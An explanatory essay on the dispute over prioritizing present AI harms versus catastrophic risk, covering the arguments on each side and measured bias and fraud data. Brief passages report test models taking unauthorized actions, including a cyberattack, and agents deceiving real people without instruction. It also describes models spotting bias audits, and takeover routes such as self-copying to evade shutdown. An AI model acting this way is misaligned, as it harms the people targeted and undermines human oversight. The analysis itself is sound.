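# Prioritizing Present AI Harms over Catastrophic Risk in Policy and Funding

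## What the dispute is about

People who make policy for artificial intelligence (AI) or fund research on it disagree about which of its dangers to address first. Some want laws and funding to focus mainly on harm AI already does, such as discrimination, fraud and job loss. Others give equal or greater weight to the chance that much more capable systems will one day kill very large numbers of people, or everyone. The disagreement affects which bills legislators take up and which projects foundations fund. It is rather bitter, because many critics think warnings of extinction are harmful in themselves and draw attention away from people AI is hurting now.

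### The main terms

*Present harms* are damage that AI systems in use already cause or help people cause. They include discrimination, fraud, job loss and sexual deepfakes, which are fabricated sexual images of real people. A much-cited example comes from American courts, where many judges consult software that estimates how likely a defendant is to reoffend. In May 2016, the nonprofit newsroom ProPublica investigated the software and found that it was almost twice as likely to wrongly flag a defendant as a future reoffender if the defendant was black rather than white (Crawford and Calo, 2016, *There Is a Blind Spot in AI Research*).

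*Catastrophic risk* is the chance that AI causes harm on a very large scale, such as mass deaths. A terrorist group might use an AI model to help make a pathogen and start a pandemic. Writers set different thresholds for how large the harm must be, or leave the threshold vague. Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *What Is AI Safety?*, use the phrase for any risk of large-scale harm, while lawmakers tend to specify a number of deaths or a sum of money.

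*Existential risk* is catastrophic risk that involves human extinction or a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. The usual example is an AI system that pursues its own goals, escapes human control and kills everyone. A common definition, which appears in the University of Washington's *Sky-is-falling scenarios distract from risks AI poses today*, also includes outcomes that would "permanently or drastically curtail" the potential of intelligent life. A dictatorship that nobody could ever overthrow because AI did its policing might qualify. A pandemic that killed a tenth of humanity would be catastrophic but probably not existential.

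One kind of event can be both a present harm and a catastrophic risk, because "present" concerns time and "catastrophic" concerns size. AI-enabled cyberattack is the clearest case. In 2026, models that Anthropic and OpenAI were testing took unauthorized actions in the real world, including an attack on the infrastructure of another AI company, Hugging Face, according to Nolan (2026) in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*. That attack was a present harm. Three years earlier, *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023) had already named cybersecurity as one of the fields in which governments most feared the risks of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time. The same capability, used against hospitals or a power grid, could kill many people. A law that made companies test such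 models more securely would therefore be hard to classify as addressing only present harms or only catastrophic risk.

Many writers use the labels "near-term" and "long-term" instead. In *Views on AI aren't binary*, Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2024) object that both are inaccurate, because bias and inequality will persist for the foreseeable future and failures to control AI may do serious damage within a decade. They add that "near-term" can make people who work on bias seem short-sighted, while "long-term" can flatter those who focus on catastrophic risk.

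### Three claims that need separating

Critics of the catastrophe warnings typically argue that AI is not going to wipe us out, so we should deal with present harms, and that talk of extinction distracts from them. This argument combines three claims. The first is a forecast that extinction from AI is unlikely. The second, the *present-harms-first view*, is a judgment that policy and funding should favor present harms over catastrophic risk. The third, the *distraction claim*, is that attention to catastrophic risk reduces attention or resources for present harms. People who accept one of these claims often accept the others, but none of them follows from the other two.

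Even if extinction is very unlikely, catastrophe might still deserve priority, because a pandemic that killed ten million people would fall far short of extinction and could be much more probable. Some philosophers also argue that even a tiny chance of losing everything should outweigh smaller, more certain losses. And if overall public interest in AI is growing, the people who work on bias need not lose anything when others start to worry about pandemics. Under these conditions, the forecast that extinction is unlikely would be right, but the present-harms-first view and the distraction claim would both be wrong.

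Suppose that extinction is a serious possibility, but nobody knows of a law or research program that would make it less likely, whereas hiring more investigators would certainly reduce fraud. A government would then do more good by spending on fraud investigators, so the present-harms-first view would be correct even though the reassuring forecast was false. The distraction claim could also be false, if the two kinds of work drew on different donors and went before different committees.

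The distraction claim can also be true on its own. If catastrophe is likely enough to deserve priority and a legislature has time for only one AI bill a year, it would be right to take up a bill on pandemics instead of one on discrimination in hiring. Attention to catastrophe would still leave victims of discrimination worse off.

Critics hold these claims in different combinations. In *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, Müller and Spielkamp set out the position of AlgorithmWatch, a European watchdog group. They say they take long-term risks seriously, including those from increasingly powerful models, but want the work to start from concrete harms and people's rights. They also believe that speculation about superintelligence, meaning AI that exceeds human abilities in most domains, pulls resources away from addressing those harms. So they accept both the present-harms-first view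 and the distraction claim, and neither depends on a confident forecast that extinction will not happen. Evidence that the risk of extinction was higher than they had thought would not be enough to refute them.

The reverse of the distraction claim is that attention to present harms reduces preparation for catastrophe. Bristow and colleagues report a version of it, in which some people who fear uncontrollable AI compare an exclusive concern with algorithmic harms to rearranging deck chairs on the Titanic.

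### Ethics and safety

Most accounts describe the dispute as one between two research communities. *AI ethics* grew out of studies of algorithmic bias and fairness, along with critical theory and the social study of science and technology. *AI safety* has its roots in mid-twentieth-century problems about how to control machines, but many of its current members joined to prevent existential risk. Many of them sympathize with effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and calculation to work out how to do the most good, or with longtermism, the view that effects on the far future should weigh most heavily in present decisions.

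Bristow and colleagues describe the stereotype of each group but warn that they do not endorse either one. The stereotypical ethics researcher cares about inequality and the treatment of workers, traces AI's problems to society rather than to code, regards recent progress in AI as hype, and holds developers responsible for what they build. The stereotypical safety researcher fears extinction and sees the problem as a technical one of specifying human goals precisely enough for a machine. This researcher believes the claims about recent progress and thinks that competition between companies and countries leaves developers with little choice.

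In Bristow and colleagues' view, the root difference between AI safety and AI ethics researchers is arguably about probability. Safety researchers generally expect that, if the technology keeps developing, people will eventually be able to build autonomous agents that nobody can control. Ethics researchers think the chance of this in the foreseeable future is negligible, if it is possible at all. The groups also differ in values. Safety work tends to be utilitarian and aims to protect the greatest number of people, including future generations, while ethics work tends to put the worst off first. So even two researchers who agreed on every probability could want to spend the same budget differently.

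Even so, dividing people into two camps leaves out a lot. Members of both think that technology companies usually fail to take responsibility seriously, and they support many of the same proposals for regulation. Bristow and colleagues list several other questions on which people do not divide by camp, including whether AI will soon do most economically useful work, whether the power of AI companies is antidemocratic, and whether it is dangerous to release powerful models openly. Someone may also disagree with both camps by rejecting the warnings of extinction and concluding that AI needs hardly any new law.

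Harding and Kirk-Giannini go further and argue that the boundary itself is a mistake. They define an AI safety project as one that aims to prevent or reduce harms of any size from AI systems. They think many safety researchers would accept this definition if asked, but treat bias, misinformation and privacy as marginal in practice. The two kinds of work share many methods. Testers who check whether a chatbot will produce hate speech can use much the same approach to check whether it will explain how to make a dangerous chemical. Researchers who examine a model's internal workings may be looking for deception or for discrimination. Harding and Kirk-Giannini care about the label because it influences whom politicians treat as experts. However, their argument is about how the field should define itself, and it doesn't establish how far the two groups would agree if they sat on the same committee.

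### From 2016 to 2026

The complaint predates today's chatbots. In October 2016 the White House published a report on the future of AI, following four workshops that Kate Crawford and Ryan Calo had helped to organize. That week Crawford and Calo wrote in the journal *Nature* that the workshops had exposed a lack of agreed methods for assessing AI's sustained effects on the people subject to it, even though hospitals, courts, banks and employers were already using the technology. They wrote that hypothetical cases dominated public debate, above all the possibility of a superintelligent machine that rules or destroys humanity.

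One of Crawford and Calo's examples, which doesn't involve prejudice, is a system researchers built to predict which hospital patients would develop complications from pneumonia. It worked well in most situations, but it advised doctors to send patients with asthma home, even though asthma puts them at high risk. The hospital had always moved these patients straight to intensive care, so they rarely appeared in the training records as people who had needed further care. Crawford and Calo wanted funders to pay for "social-systems analysis", which would examine the hospital's rules and the patients' circumstances as well as the software. They also complained about what researchers and commentators were choosing to think about, which was an early and fairly modest form of the distraction claim.

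In 2023 the argument reached governments and the general public. That March the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with existential risk, published an open letter calling on AI companies to pause training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, for at least six months. More than 30,000 people signed it. Other researchers replied angrily that the letter focused on speculative risks and ignored harms the industry was already causing.

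A shorter text followed on May 30. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) announced a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be "a global priority", alongside pandemics, nuclear war and other dangers to whole societies. The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited computer scientists in the world, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, but no leader of Meta. The statement does not mention present harms or rank extinction above them. In the press release, the Center added that it was crucial to address the harms people were already feeling, and its director, Dan Hendrycks, named misuse and misinformation among the immediate risks. Critics who read the statement as dismissing present harms were objecting more to its emphasis than to its content.

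On November 1 and 2, 2023, the British government held the first international AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. The summit was meant to identify next steps for the safe development of frontier AI, according to the UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023). Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union agreed to the Bletchley Declaration, which both sides of the dispute could quote. The signatories called fairness, privacy and the reduction of bias critically important and urgent. They also warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models, and the declaration's closing agenda for joint action deals with frontier risk.

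Since then, the strongest AI models have become agents that carry out long tasks with little supervision. As of late 2026, they often finish software jobs that would take a skilled person a day or more. On September 8, OpenAI presented its AI's solution to a famous open problem about the equations of fluid flow. Nolan writes that the company also told reporters it had begun training a significantly more powerful model in August. More than a billion people use AI, and it plays a part in decisions about jobs, housing, health care and criminal justice.

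The dispute revived that autumn, this time with warnings from inside the companies. In July more than 1,300 employees of leading AI developers had called for tools to deliberately slow automated AI development. Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned on September 8, the date given in Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026), and wrote that AI companies were "gambling with our lives". His post passed 150 million views, according to Constantin's *The AI extinction warning that split Silicon Valley* (2026). Researchers had left AI companies with similar warnings before, but Nolan points out that it was unusual for people still employed at Anthropic to agree in public. Evan Hubinger, who leads its alignment science team, put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade at more than 10 percent. His colleague Samuel Marks pointed to the recent cyberattacks, which gave people who feared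 catastrophe a real incident to cite as well as thought experiments. A senior Pentagon official dismissed the warning as a "doom loop".

Critics who stress present harms answered within days. In *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, Marcus (2026) defended Coxon against personal attacks and valued his posts as testimony about what people at the companies believe. But Marcus, a longtime skeptic of the industry's claims, also wrote that AI was already doing harm and that a constant focus on the end of the world had made matters worse. He and Hubinger plainly disagree, but their statements do not literally contradict each other, because Marcus rules out extinction by 2030 in his headline and Hubinger's estimate covers a decade.

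On September 16 Richard Seymour argued, in Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026), that insiders who warn of extinction are advertising the importance of their own work. Coxon had already told an interviewer that he left Anthropic two months before his shares would have vested, and so had nothing to gain from raising its valuation. That is a fair answer about his own motives, but it doesn't settle whether such warnings attract investors anyway.

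On October 1, after winning a Right Livelihood Award, Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist and prominent critic of the industry, called claims of existential risk overblown in the Democracy Now! interview *The Real Existential Risk Is AI CEOs Avoiding Oversight* (2026). She accused AI company heads of marketing unreliable systems as superintelligent while lobbying to regulate themselves and escape liability under existing laws.

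## Reasons for putting present harms first

People who put present harms first give three main reasons: extinction from AI is improbable, nobody can estimate its probability well enough to act on the estimate, and people whom AI is hurting now have a special claim to help. Someone can hold any of these without the others. The first two are hard to combine, because someone who thinks nobody can estimate the probability of extinction shouldn't be very confident that it is low.

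### Probability

The argument from probability runs as follows.

1. AI could cause human extinction only after several unlikely developments.
2. At each of them, people could see the danger and intervene.
3. So extinction from AI is very unlikely, and people would have warning before it became likely.
4. Policy should put harms that are happening now ahead of a very unlikely danger that would come with a warning.
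5. Therefore policy should put present harms first.

Four AI researchers, one of them a vice president at Google, published the best-known version of this argument in the magazine *Noema* in July 2023. In *The Illusion Of AI’s Existential Risk*, Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues write that one species drives another extinct by competing for the same resources, hunting or over-consuming it, or changing the climate or habitat. They argue that none of these applies to AI. A superintelligence would have reason to preserve humanity because people supply its electricity, chips and networks, much as humans have reason to preserve the plants that make oxygen. It could do without people only if machines took over mining, shipping, power generation and chip manufacture, and robotics advances far more slowly than software. AI could kill huge numbers of people if a government gave it control of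 weapons of mass destruction, but others could see that coming and try to stop it. Its effect on the climate depends on how many data centers people choose to build.

Richards and colleagues call these points "checkpoints". They consider the objection that a superintelligence could manipulate people into building its power plants or firing its weapons. In response, they propose tackling the AI scams and misinformation that already exist, with the kind of training and software companies use against phishing.

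They accept that flawed AI in a nuclear weapons system could kill millions, and they support some research on extinction. But they reject treating extinction by superintelligent AI as a global priority on a level with climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. Their argument therefore does not apply to catastrophes short of extinction.

A long list of necessary steps can also make an outcome look less likely than it is. If five independent steps each have an even chance of happening, the chance of all five is about 3 percent, but these steps are not independent. A company that had built a superintelligence would have a strong commercial reason to automate factories with it, and a government that feared a rival might well give it weapons. There may also be other routes to extinction, each of which adds to the total risk.

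Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, reconstruct the argument with five checkpoints, at which people decide whether to build a superintelligence, whether to give up control of the resources it needs, whether to automate the whole economy, whether to give the superintelligence access to weapons of mass destruction, and whether to shut it down. (Uuk works at the Future of Life Institute, which published the pause letter.) They think the remaining checkpoints offer little protection once a superintelligence exists, because it would by definition exceed humans at planning and persuasion. It could make money on financial markets, hack into military networks instead of waiting for access, and copy itself to many places before anyone tried to turn it off.

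This reply depends heavily on the definition. An AI that could foresee and defeat every human countermeasure would get past every checkpoint. But the first dangerous systems may not be that capable, and a shutdown might well work against weaker ones.

Swoboda and colleagues see more promise in the decision whether to build a superintelligence at all. The psychologist Steven Pinker's advice was "don't build one". To follow it, people would have to recognize a dangerous system in advance and cooperate to prevent it. Developers have often failed to predict what their models could do, and no leading company joined the six-month pause. Swoboda and colleagues point out that the pause letter was itself an attempt to use a checkpoint. Checkpoints help only if someone is watching for them and has the power to act, and funding that work counts as spending on catastrophic risk.

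Richards and colleagues also suggested that if most AI researchers really thought extinction plausible, those researchers would want to stop the research or have it controlled the way governments control nuclear weapons, and that they don't. The employees' appeal of July 2026 has weakened that inference.

A related argument, which Swoboda and colleagues call the argument from human frailty, is that AI threatens humanity only in combination with human failings, such as careless design, overconfident use or partisan regulation. If so, society can reduce the danger by correcting those failings, which it already has good reason to do. It therefore has little need to spend much on studying AI takeovers.

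Swoboda and colleagues agree that correcting familiar failings would reduce many serious risks, but they argue that researchers may still need to study takeovers to find out which failings matter most. Danger could also arise without any obvious failing, for example if several research groups each made a harmless advance and the advances proved dangerous in combination. If defenders count combining them carelessly as a failing too, then every technological accident comes from human frailty, and the advice to correct it becomes too general to be useful. People may also be unable to overcome their failings well enough, and with a superintelligence they might get only one chance. Swoboda and colleagues note that Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun, another leading computer scientist, assess the risk so differently that at least one set of experts must be fundamentally wrong.

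The philosopher Huw Price (2024) argues in *Big bang, low bar* that even if extinction is improbable, that alone would not justify setting it aside, because the worse an outcome would be, the less likely it has to be before anyone can safely ignore it. His main example is the space shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded in 1986 and killed its crew of seven. NASA's managers said they aimed for a risk of catastrophic failure of 1 in 100,000, but its engineers put the actual risk at about 1 in 100 launches. Because extinction would put eight billion lives at stake, Price suggests using the rate for commercial aviation, roughly one serious accident per ten million flights, as a very crude upper limit on acceptable risk. He doesn't explain whether the equivalent of a flight for AI would be a year, a new model or something else, so the number is only an illustration. Still, his principle requires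 critics to show that extinction is extremely unlikely, which the checkpoints argument does not come close to doing.

One objection is that anybody could then demand anything by describing a terrible enough outcome. Price thinks this objection is reasonable in general but not here, because the probabilities people claim for an AI disaster are far from tiny. Richards and colleagues compare AI to asteroids, on which the world spends relatively little because a large impact is improbable. But astronomers do watch for asteroids, and they can calculate the odds of an impact.

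### Knowledge

Nobody can do the same for AI, and the second ground starts from there.

1. A government that restricts people or imposes costs on them should be able to justify this with evidence.
2. Nobody has a sound basis for estimating the probability of an AI catastrophe.
3. Investigators can measure present harms and test remedies for them.
4. Therefore laws and money should go first to present harms.

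In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor (2024) examine how a forecaster might justify a probability. An insurer estimates a driver's risk from past accidents among similar drivers, who form a *reference class*. Extinction by AI has no useful reference class, because we can't infer from extinct animals or the Industrial Revolution whether people will build a superintelligence or lose control of it. Astronomers can use physics to extrapolate from thousands of small asteroid impacts to rare large ones, but there is no comparable theory of AI.

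That leaves personal judgment, which varies widely. In a forecasting tournament in late 2022, after participants had spent months trying to persuade one another, the median AI expert put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 at 3 percent, while the median specialist in forecasting put it at 0.38 percent. Among the AI experts, a quarter gave 12 percent or more, and another quarter gave 0.25 percent or less.

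Narayanan and Kapoor use a thought experiment to show that policymakers can't rely on track records to decide whose forecasts of rare events to trust. Two forecasters know the true probability of every event, but one never gives a figure below 1 percent. When the true risk is one in a million, this forecaster overstates it by a factor of 10,000. Yet under a standard scoring rule, it would take around a hundred million forecasts to be 95 percent sure that the more accurate forecaster would have the better score. Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that estimates of AI risk are too high, because people who expect AI to change the world are more likely to go into AI research.

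In *A case for nuanced risk assessment*, a product manager at the forecasting website Metaculus answered that forecasts make people accountable by showing who predicts AI progress well. Narayanan and Kapoor also see value in forecasting AI progress, but they object to basing policy on forecasts of extinction, because nobody can check those until it is too late.

*AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay by Narayanan and Kapoor for the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, sets out a broader view. It argues that AI resembles earlier general-purpose technologies such as electricity, and that it may change society a great deal, but organizations will adopt it slowly and people will stay in control. Narayanan and Kapoor call a risk "speculative" if its true level might be zero and further research could establish whether it is. In early 2025, for example, astronomers gave an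 asteroid known as YR4 a 2 percent chance of hitting Earth in 2032. The asteroid was already on a course that would either hit or miss, and further measurements settled which. The risk of nuclear war is not speculative in this sense, because it depends on decisions nobody has yet made.

Narayanan and Kapoor consider catastrophic misalignment, in which an advanced AI does enormous damage by acting against the intentions of its developer or user, by far the most speculative risk they discuss. They doubt that anyone would give such a system much power. In their example, a robot told to get paperclips from the store as quickly as possible ignores traffic laws or tries to steal the paperclips. Its owners would shut it down and redesign it long before they trusted it with anything more important. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that if AI is normal technology, discrimination, job losses, mass surveillance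 and the concentration of power matter far more than the catastrophic risks, because these harms arise when people and organizations use AI to advance their own interests.

*AI is not normal technology* (2026) replies that AI's effects may arrive gradually at first even if AI is unlike earlier technologies. Still, the rapid progress of 2026 doesn't by itself refute Narayanan and Kapoor, because their claim is mainly about how fast organizations adopt AI. They wrote in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* that people who came round to their view because a new model had disappointed them might have misunderstood it. But slow adoption gives little comfort about misuse, because attackers don't have to wait for organizations to adopt AI, as Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledged in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026).

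A more general reply is that a lack of data is not evidence of safety. Price observes that the *Challenger* engineers had no large statistical trials to rely on either. Doing nothing is also a choice, so a decision is unavoidable, and rough expert judgment may be the only basis for it. A reader commenting on the 2024 essay similarly asks how Narayanan and Kapoor can be confident that restricting AI development is unnecessary and would probably increase the danger if the estimates are so unreliable.

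Narayanan and Kapoor place the burden of proof on those who want to restrict other people's freedom, whereas Price places it on those who want to dismiss a possible disaster. Both positions seem reasonable, and often they don't conflict. A ban on releasing powerful models openly would restrict a lot of people, so it needs a strong justification, but requiring companies to report dangerous incidents would restrict hardly anyone. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend such reporting, along with early-warning systems and protection for whistleblowers, because these measures would help whatever AI turns out to be. So the unreliability of forecasts is a good argument against some responses to catastrophic risk, but a poor one for ignoring the risk. It also doesn't count against laws on present harms such as deepfakes, as a review in the legal journal Jotwell points out.

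Some hazards that used to be speculative have also been appearing in tests. In spring 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, reported that the length of the cyber tasks these models could complete on their own had been doubling every few months, and that the pace was increasing. It also found that some models could now carry out a multi-step simulated cyberattack from start to finish. In July, during one of AISI's tests, AI agents took unauthorized action against real people and organizations on the internet, including deception that nobody had told them to use. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes this kind of deception as "largely theoretical" until recently. However, AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off some safeguards, it found no resulting real-world harm, and it could not be sure how far the agents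 understood that their targets were real.

Narayanan and Kapoor think this sort of observation can make a risk less speculative. It still doesn't supply the missing probability of extinction, and an agent that misbehaves in a test is very far from one that could kill everyone. The evidence also gives some support to both sides of the argument about checkpoints. People noticed what the agents were doing and stopped it, as Richards and colleagues would expect. However, AISI wrote that in several cases the margin was narrow and depended on human vigilance, and that no technical barrier would reliably stop a more capable agent.

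The claim that present harms are measurable also needs qualifying. An investigator can count the errors in a court's software or add up losses to fraud, but it is much harder to measure how far AI has eroded social trust. Narayanan and Kapoor note that research on the harms of social media is still inconclusive. They also say that very little is known about how criminals and other attackers actually use AI, and that the main database of AI incidents depends on what the news reports.

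### Justice

Someone who thought extinction quite likely, and who trusted the forecasts, might still put present harms first for reasons of justice.

1. AI systems are harming identifiable people now, and many of them were already disadvantaged.
2. Companies and other institutions profit from those systems.
3. Those who profit from harming people owe them protection and repair, and benefits to others do not cancel the debt.
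4. Therefore present harms have the first claim on policy and funding.

In *Beyond the robot apocalypse* (2024), the bioethicists Jecker, Atuire and colleagues call for "AI justice" as well as AI safety. They object that effective altruists add up well-being impartially, so the trillions of people who may live in the future can outweigh those AI is hurting today. In their view, ethics should first ensure that people living now can lead minimally good lives, and should address global inequalities of wealth and power. They would begin by questioning the power of large technology companies, whose pursuit of profit can blind them to discrimination and the exploitation of workers. They want the affected communities to help decide on the remedies.

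Müller and Spielkamp argue from rights. If you multiply even a 1 percent chance of extinction by all the generations it would prevent, the result outweighs anything that affects only the present. They argue that this calculation looks neutral but leaves out dignity and justice because these are hard to quantify. On a rights-based view, a court that jails someone because of discriminatory software wrongs that person, even if other people benefit. They also suspect that such calculations neglect dangers with complicated causes. For example, human rights violations might weaken democracy until governments could no longer cooperate against threats to humanity's existence, which they consider about as plausible a route to collapse as misaligned AI. They admit that empirical research would be needed to show how common this neglect is.

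Müller and Spielkamp think immediate harms lose out to imagined catastrophes because they are harder to quantify. This is in tension with the argument about knowledge, which favors putting present harms first because investigators can measure them. Both arguments can be true of different harms, but a critic who uses both should explain which harms each applies to.

Both groups ask for accountability and for a say for the people affected, but neither explicitly demands repair. That further demand relies on the familiar moral idea that whoever profits from an injury should repair it.

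The strongest reply is that these principles also apply to catastrophe. Large disasters usually do the most damage to people with the least protection. In a pandemic, someone who can't work from home or afford a doctor is in more danger than someone who can. Kapoor and Narayanan warn that schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies are poorly defended against AI-enabled cyberattacks, and poorer people often have no alternative when a public service fails. A company that exposes people to a risk of death without their consent or a share of the profits arguably wrongs them even if the disaster never happens. Extinction, by contrast, would kill rich and poor alike, but it would also end any chance of compensating the people AI has already harmed.

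This reply defeats the claim that justice always puts present harms first, but it doesn't refute the duty of repair, which particular parties owe to particular people. A company whose hiring software discriminated against applicants owes them something, however likely a pandemic is. A foundation that had nothing to do with the software doesn't have that duty, and it can pay for pandemic prevention without wronging the applicants. The argument from justice therefore supports liability and compensation more than it supports any particular division of research grants.

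### If the risk is not low

If the chance of human extinction from AI this century were 10 percent, the argument from probability would fail, because it depends on the risk being very low. The checkpoints would still be useful as a list of places to intervene, and correcting human failings would still be worthwhile, but neither would be a reason to wait.

Part of the argument from knowledge would survive, because forecasts can be unreliable even when the danger is great. A government would still have reason to prefer remedies it could test and measures that help in many possible futures. But Narayanan and Kapoor's priorities depend partly on what they expect AI to become. They discuss a Metaculus forecast that gave a 96 percent chance of machines matching human intelligence before 2040. They write that if they accepted it as a forecast of real parity, they would agree that managing the transition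 safely should be a global priority. They reject that reading because the question defined intelligence by performance in exams. In 2025 they also advised policymakers to be more ready to change course if AI's trajectory changed.

The duty to repair present harms does not depend on the probability of extinction. Even if extinction were likely, a government would still owe compensation to someone it had jailed because of faulty software. But it could not reasonably delay all work on preventing extinction until it had paid every such claim. How it should divide the rest of its budget would depend on how much good each kind of spending could do.

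## Measured harm from bias, fraud and job loss

The case for putting present harms first rests partly on how large they are. Investigators can often show that a harm happened, but AI's share of it is harder to work out, because discrimination, fraud and job cuts all existed before AI. That share is how much smaller the harm would have been without AI, and hardly any official statistics measure it.

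### Bias in hiring and lending

The best recent evidence on hiring comes from *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026), which uses records of about 4.2 million real job applications made between December 2018 and December 2022. The records came from pymetrics, a company that screened applicants for 156 employers. Applicants played online games meant to measure traits such as processing speed and willingness to take risks. For each job, pymetrics trained a model to distinguish the game play of at least 50 of the employer's current staff from that of random people, and the model recommended applicants who played like the staff. The models turned down about 42 percent of applications on average, and employers typically rejected those without further review.

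American regulators judge such results by a rule of thumb called the four-fifths rule. An employer may face investigation if it selects one racial group at less than 80 percent of the rate of the most-selected group and the gap is statistically significant. Across all jobs combined, pymetrics's models were above that threshold, recommending 52.5 percent of Black applicants and 58.3 percent of White ones, a ratio of about 90 percent. But the rule is meant for individual jobs, so Bommasani and colleagues repeated the calculation for each one. About 10.6 percent of the jobs with enough data fell below the threshold for Black applicants, and those jobs drew about 26 percent of all applications from Black applicants. If the models had recommended Black applicants for those jobs at the same rate as the most-selected group, they would have recommended another 11,513 applications. The equivalent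 number for Asian applicants was 29,320.

These figures are probably underestimates, because about 60 percent of applicants did not state their race. But a result below the threshold does not prove illegal discrimination. Nobody knows what human recruiters would have done with the same applicants, so the study measures a disparity in AI decisions but not how much of it AI added.

The study also found that 4 percent of the people who applied to ten jobs got no recommendation for any of them, more than chance would produce if each decision were independent. Bommasani and colleagues ran the same test on an earlier experiment in which economists had sent about 83,000 fictitious applications to 108 large American companies. In that experiment, the number of applicants rejected by every employer was about what chance predicts. The 4 percent finding is easier to attribute to the software because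 a vendor's models can reject the same person at many companies, while a recruiter with odd tastes affects the applicants to only one.

The pymetrics models are older than the chatbots that employers can now use to read résumés, and experiments on chatbots have had rather different results. Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, told 14 language models to act as hiring managers for about 6,000 real job postings. Each model judged 24,024 pairs of fictitious candidates who were identical except that one had a distinctively Black name and the other a distinctively White one. GPT-3.5, from 2023, called back candidates with White names 2.12 percentage points more often. The companies in the economists' experiment had favored White names by 1.6 points. Of the 13 later models, nine favored Black names, by between 0.4 and 3.0 points, and four showed no significant gap.

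Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, used 40,726 requests to test five recent models on hiring, lending and medical triage. None of the 36 planned comparisons between demographic groups showed a significant difference after correction for multiple comparisons. When a model ranked several candidates, being listed first helped about as much as any demographic trait, or more. Shown the same application under four names, the models always declared a tie and, when asked the purpose of the request, usually said it was a check for bias. Vohra and Ravikiran therefore disguised the comparison by mixing applications of different quality, and still found no significant gap. They warn against treating these results as proof that any system in use is fair, and their tests of lending and triage were less sensitive than those of hiring.

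Name-swapping tests cannot show that newer models have solved the problem, because they compare candidates who are identical except for their names, and real candidates differ in other ways. The pymetrics models were not given names, and their results were still unequal. A chatbot could pass every name test and still put one group at a disadvantage by marking down gaps in employment or degrees from certain colleges.

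That possibility is part of the largest court case on AI hiring. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, sued the software company Workday in February 2023. He says he applied for more than 100 jobs through its system and got none. Some rejections came within hours. His résumé lists Morehouse College, which the plaintiffs argue could have indicated his race, according to BIN 1230's *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* (2026). The judge rejected the claim that Workday meant to discriminate but allowed the claim that its tools have unequal effects. More than 15,000 people have joined the part of the case about age.

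In November 2026 Workday asked the judge not to let applicants sue as a group. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) sets out the company's arguments, several of which dispute whether its AI caused the harm. Workday contends that there is no evidence its AI scored most of the 15,000, and that the plaintiffs' own expert declined to give an opinion on causation. It also says applicants reported the same rejections and silence from the 112 employers that had turned on one of the disputed features as from nearly 500 that had not. The court has not ruled on these claims and will hear the motions on March 9, 2027. The plaintiffs point out that Workday's recruiting software received more than 356 million applications in 2024, but that figure counts all applications, not people harmed by its AI.

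The Massachusetts Attorney General's Office's *AG Campbell Announces $2.5 Million Settlement With Student Loan Lender* (2025) describes a settlement with Earnest Operations, which had allegedly failed to reduce the risk that its AI underwriting models would disadvantage non-White and non-citizen borrowers. The settlement also resolved other alleged violations, so the $2.5 million is not a measure of any losses the models caused.

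### Fraud and sexual deepfakes

Fraud has the clearest official numbers. The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) records 1,008,597 complaints to the bureau's Internet Crime Complaint Center in 2025, with reported losses of $20.877 billion. The FBI marked 22,364 of these complaints as related to AI, with losses of $893 million. So about 2 percent of complaints and 4 percent of losses had a known link to AI. The average loss in those cases was about $40,000, roughly twice the average for all complaints.

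This was the first year the FBI's annual report included AI-assisted crime, according to iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats*. About $632 million of the AI-related losses came from investment scams, which cost victims $8.6 billion in all. The FBI cautions that the AI figures may be too low. That seems likely, because someone fooled by a cloned voice or a fluent AI-written message may never learn that AI was used, and many victims of any kind of fraud never complain to the FBI.

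The $893 million could also overstate the damage AI caused, because some of the losses might have occurred without it. The FBI attributes cryptocurrency investment scams largely to criminal organizations in Southeast Asia that use trafficked people as forced labor, and those organizations could presumably have cheated some of the same victims without a chatbot. The figure is therefore neither a minimum nor a maximum for the damage. Total reported fraud losses rose by about $4.3 billion between 2024 and 2025. Even if all the AI-related losses had been new, they would have accounted for only about a fifth of that increase.

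People aged 60 and over reported $7.7 billion in losses to internet crime in 2025, the most of any age group and more than twice as much as people in their fifties. These totals cover all complaints, whether or not they involved AI, so AI-related losses may be distributed differently by age.

Financial losses are a poor measure of sexual abuse such as sextortion, in which a criminal threatens to publish sexual images of someone unless the victim pays or sends more images. The FBI received more than 75,000 submissions about sextortion in 2025, including 11,316 from people under 20, whose reported losses averaged only about $115. It referred more than 5,700 submissions involving minors to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, which runs the main American hotline for reports of child sexual abuse material. Criminals can now fabricate sexual images from an ordinary photograph,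 but the FBI's sextortion count does not separate these from real ones.

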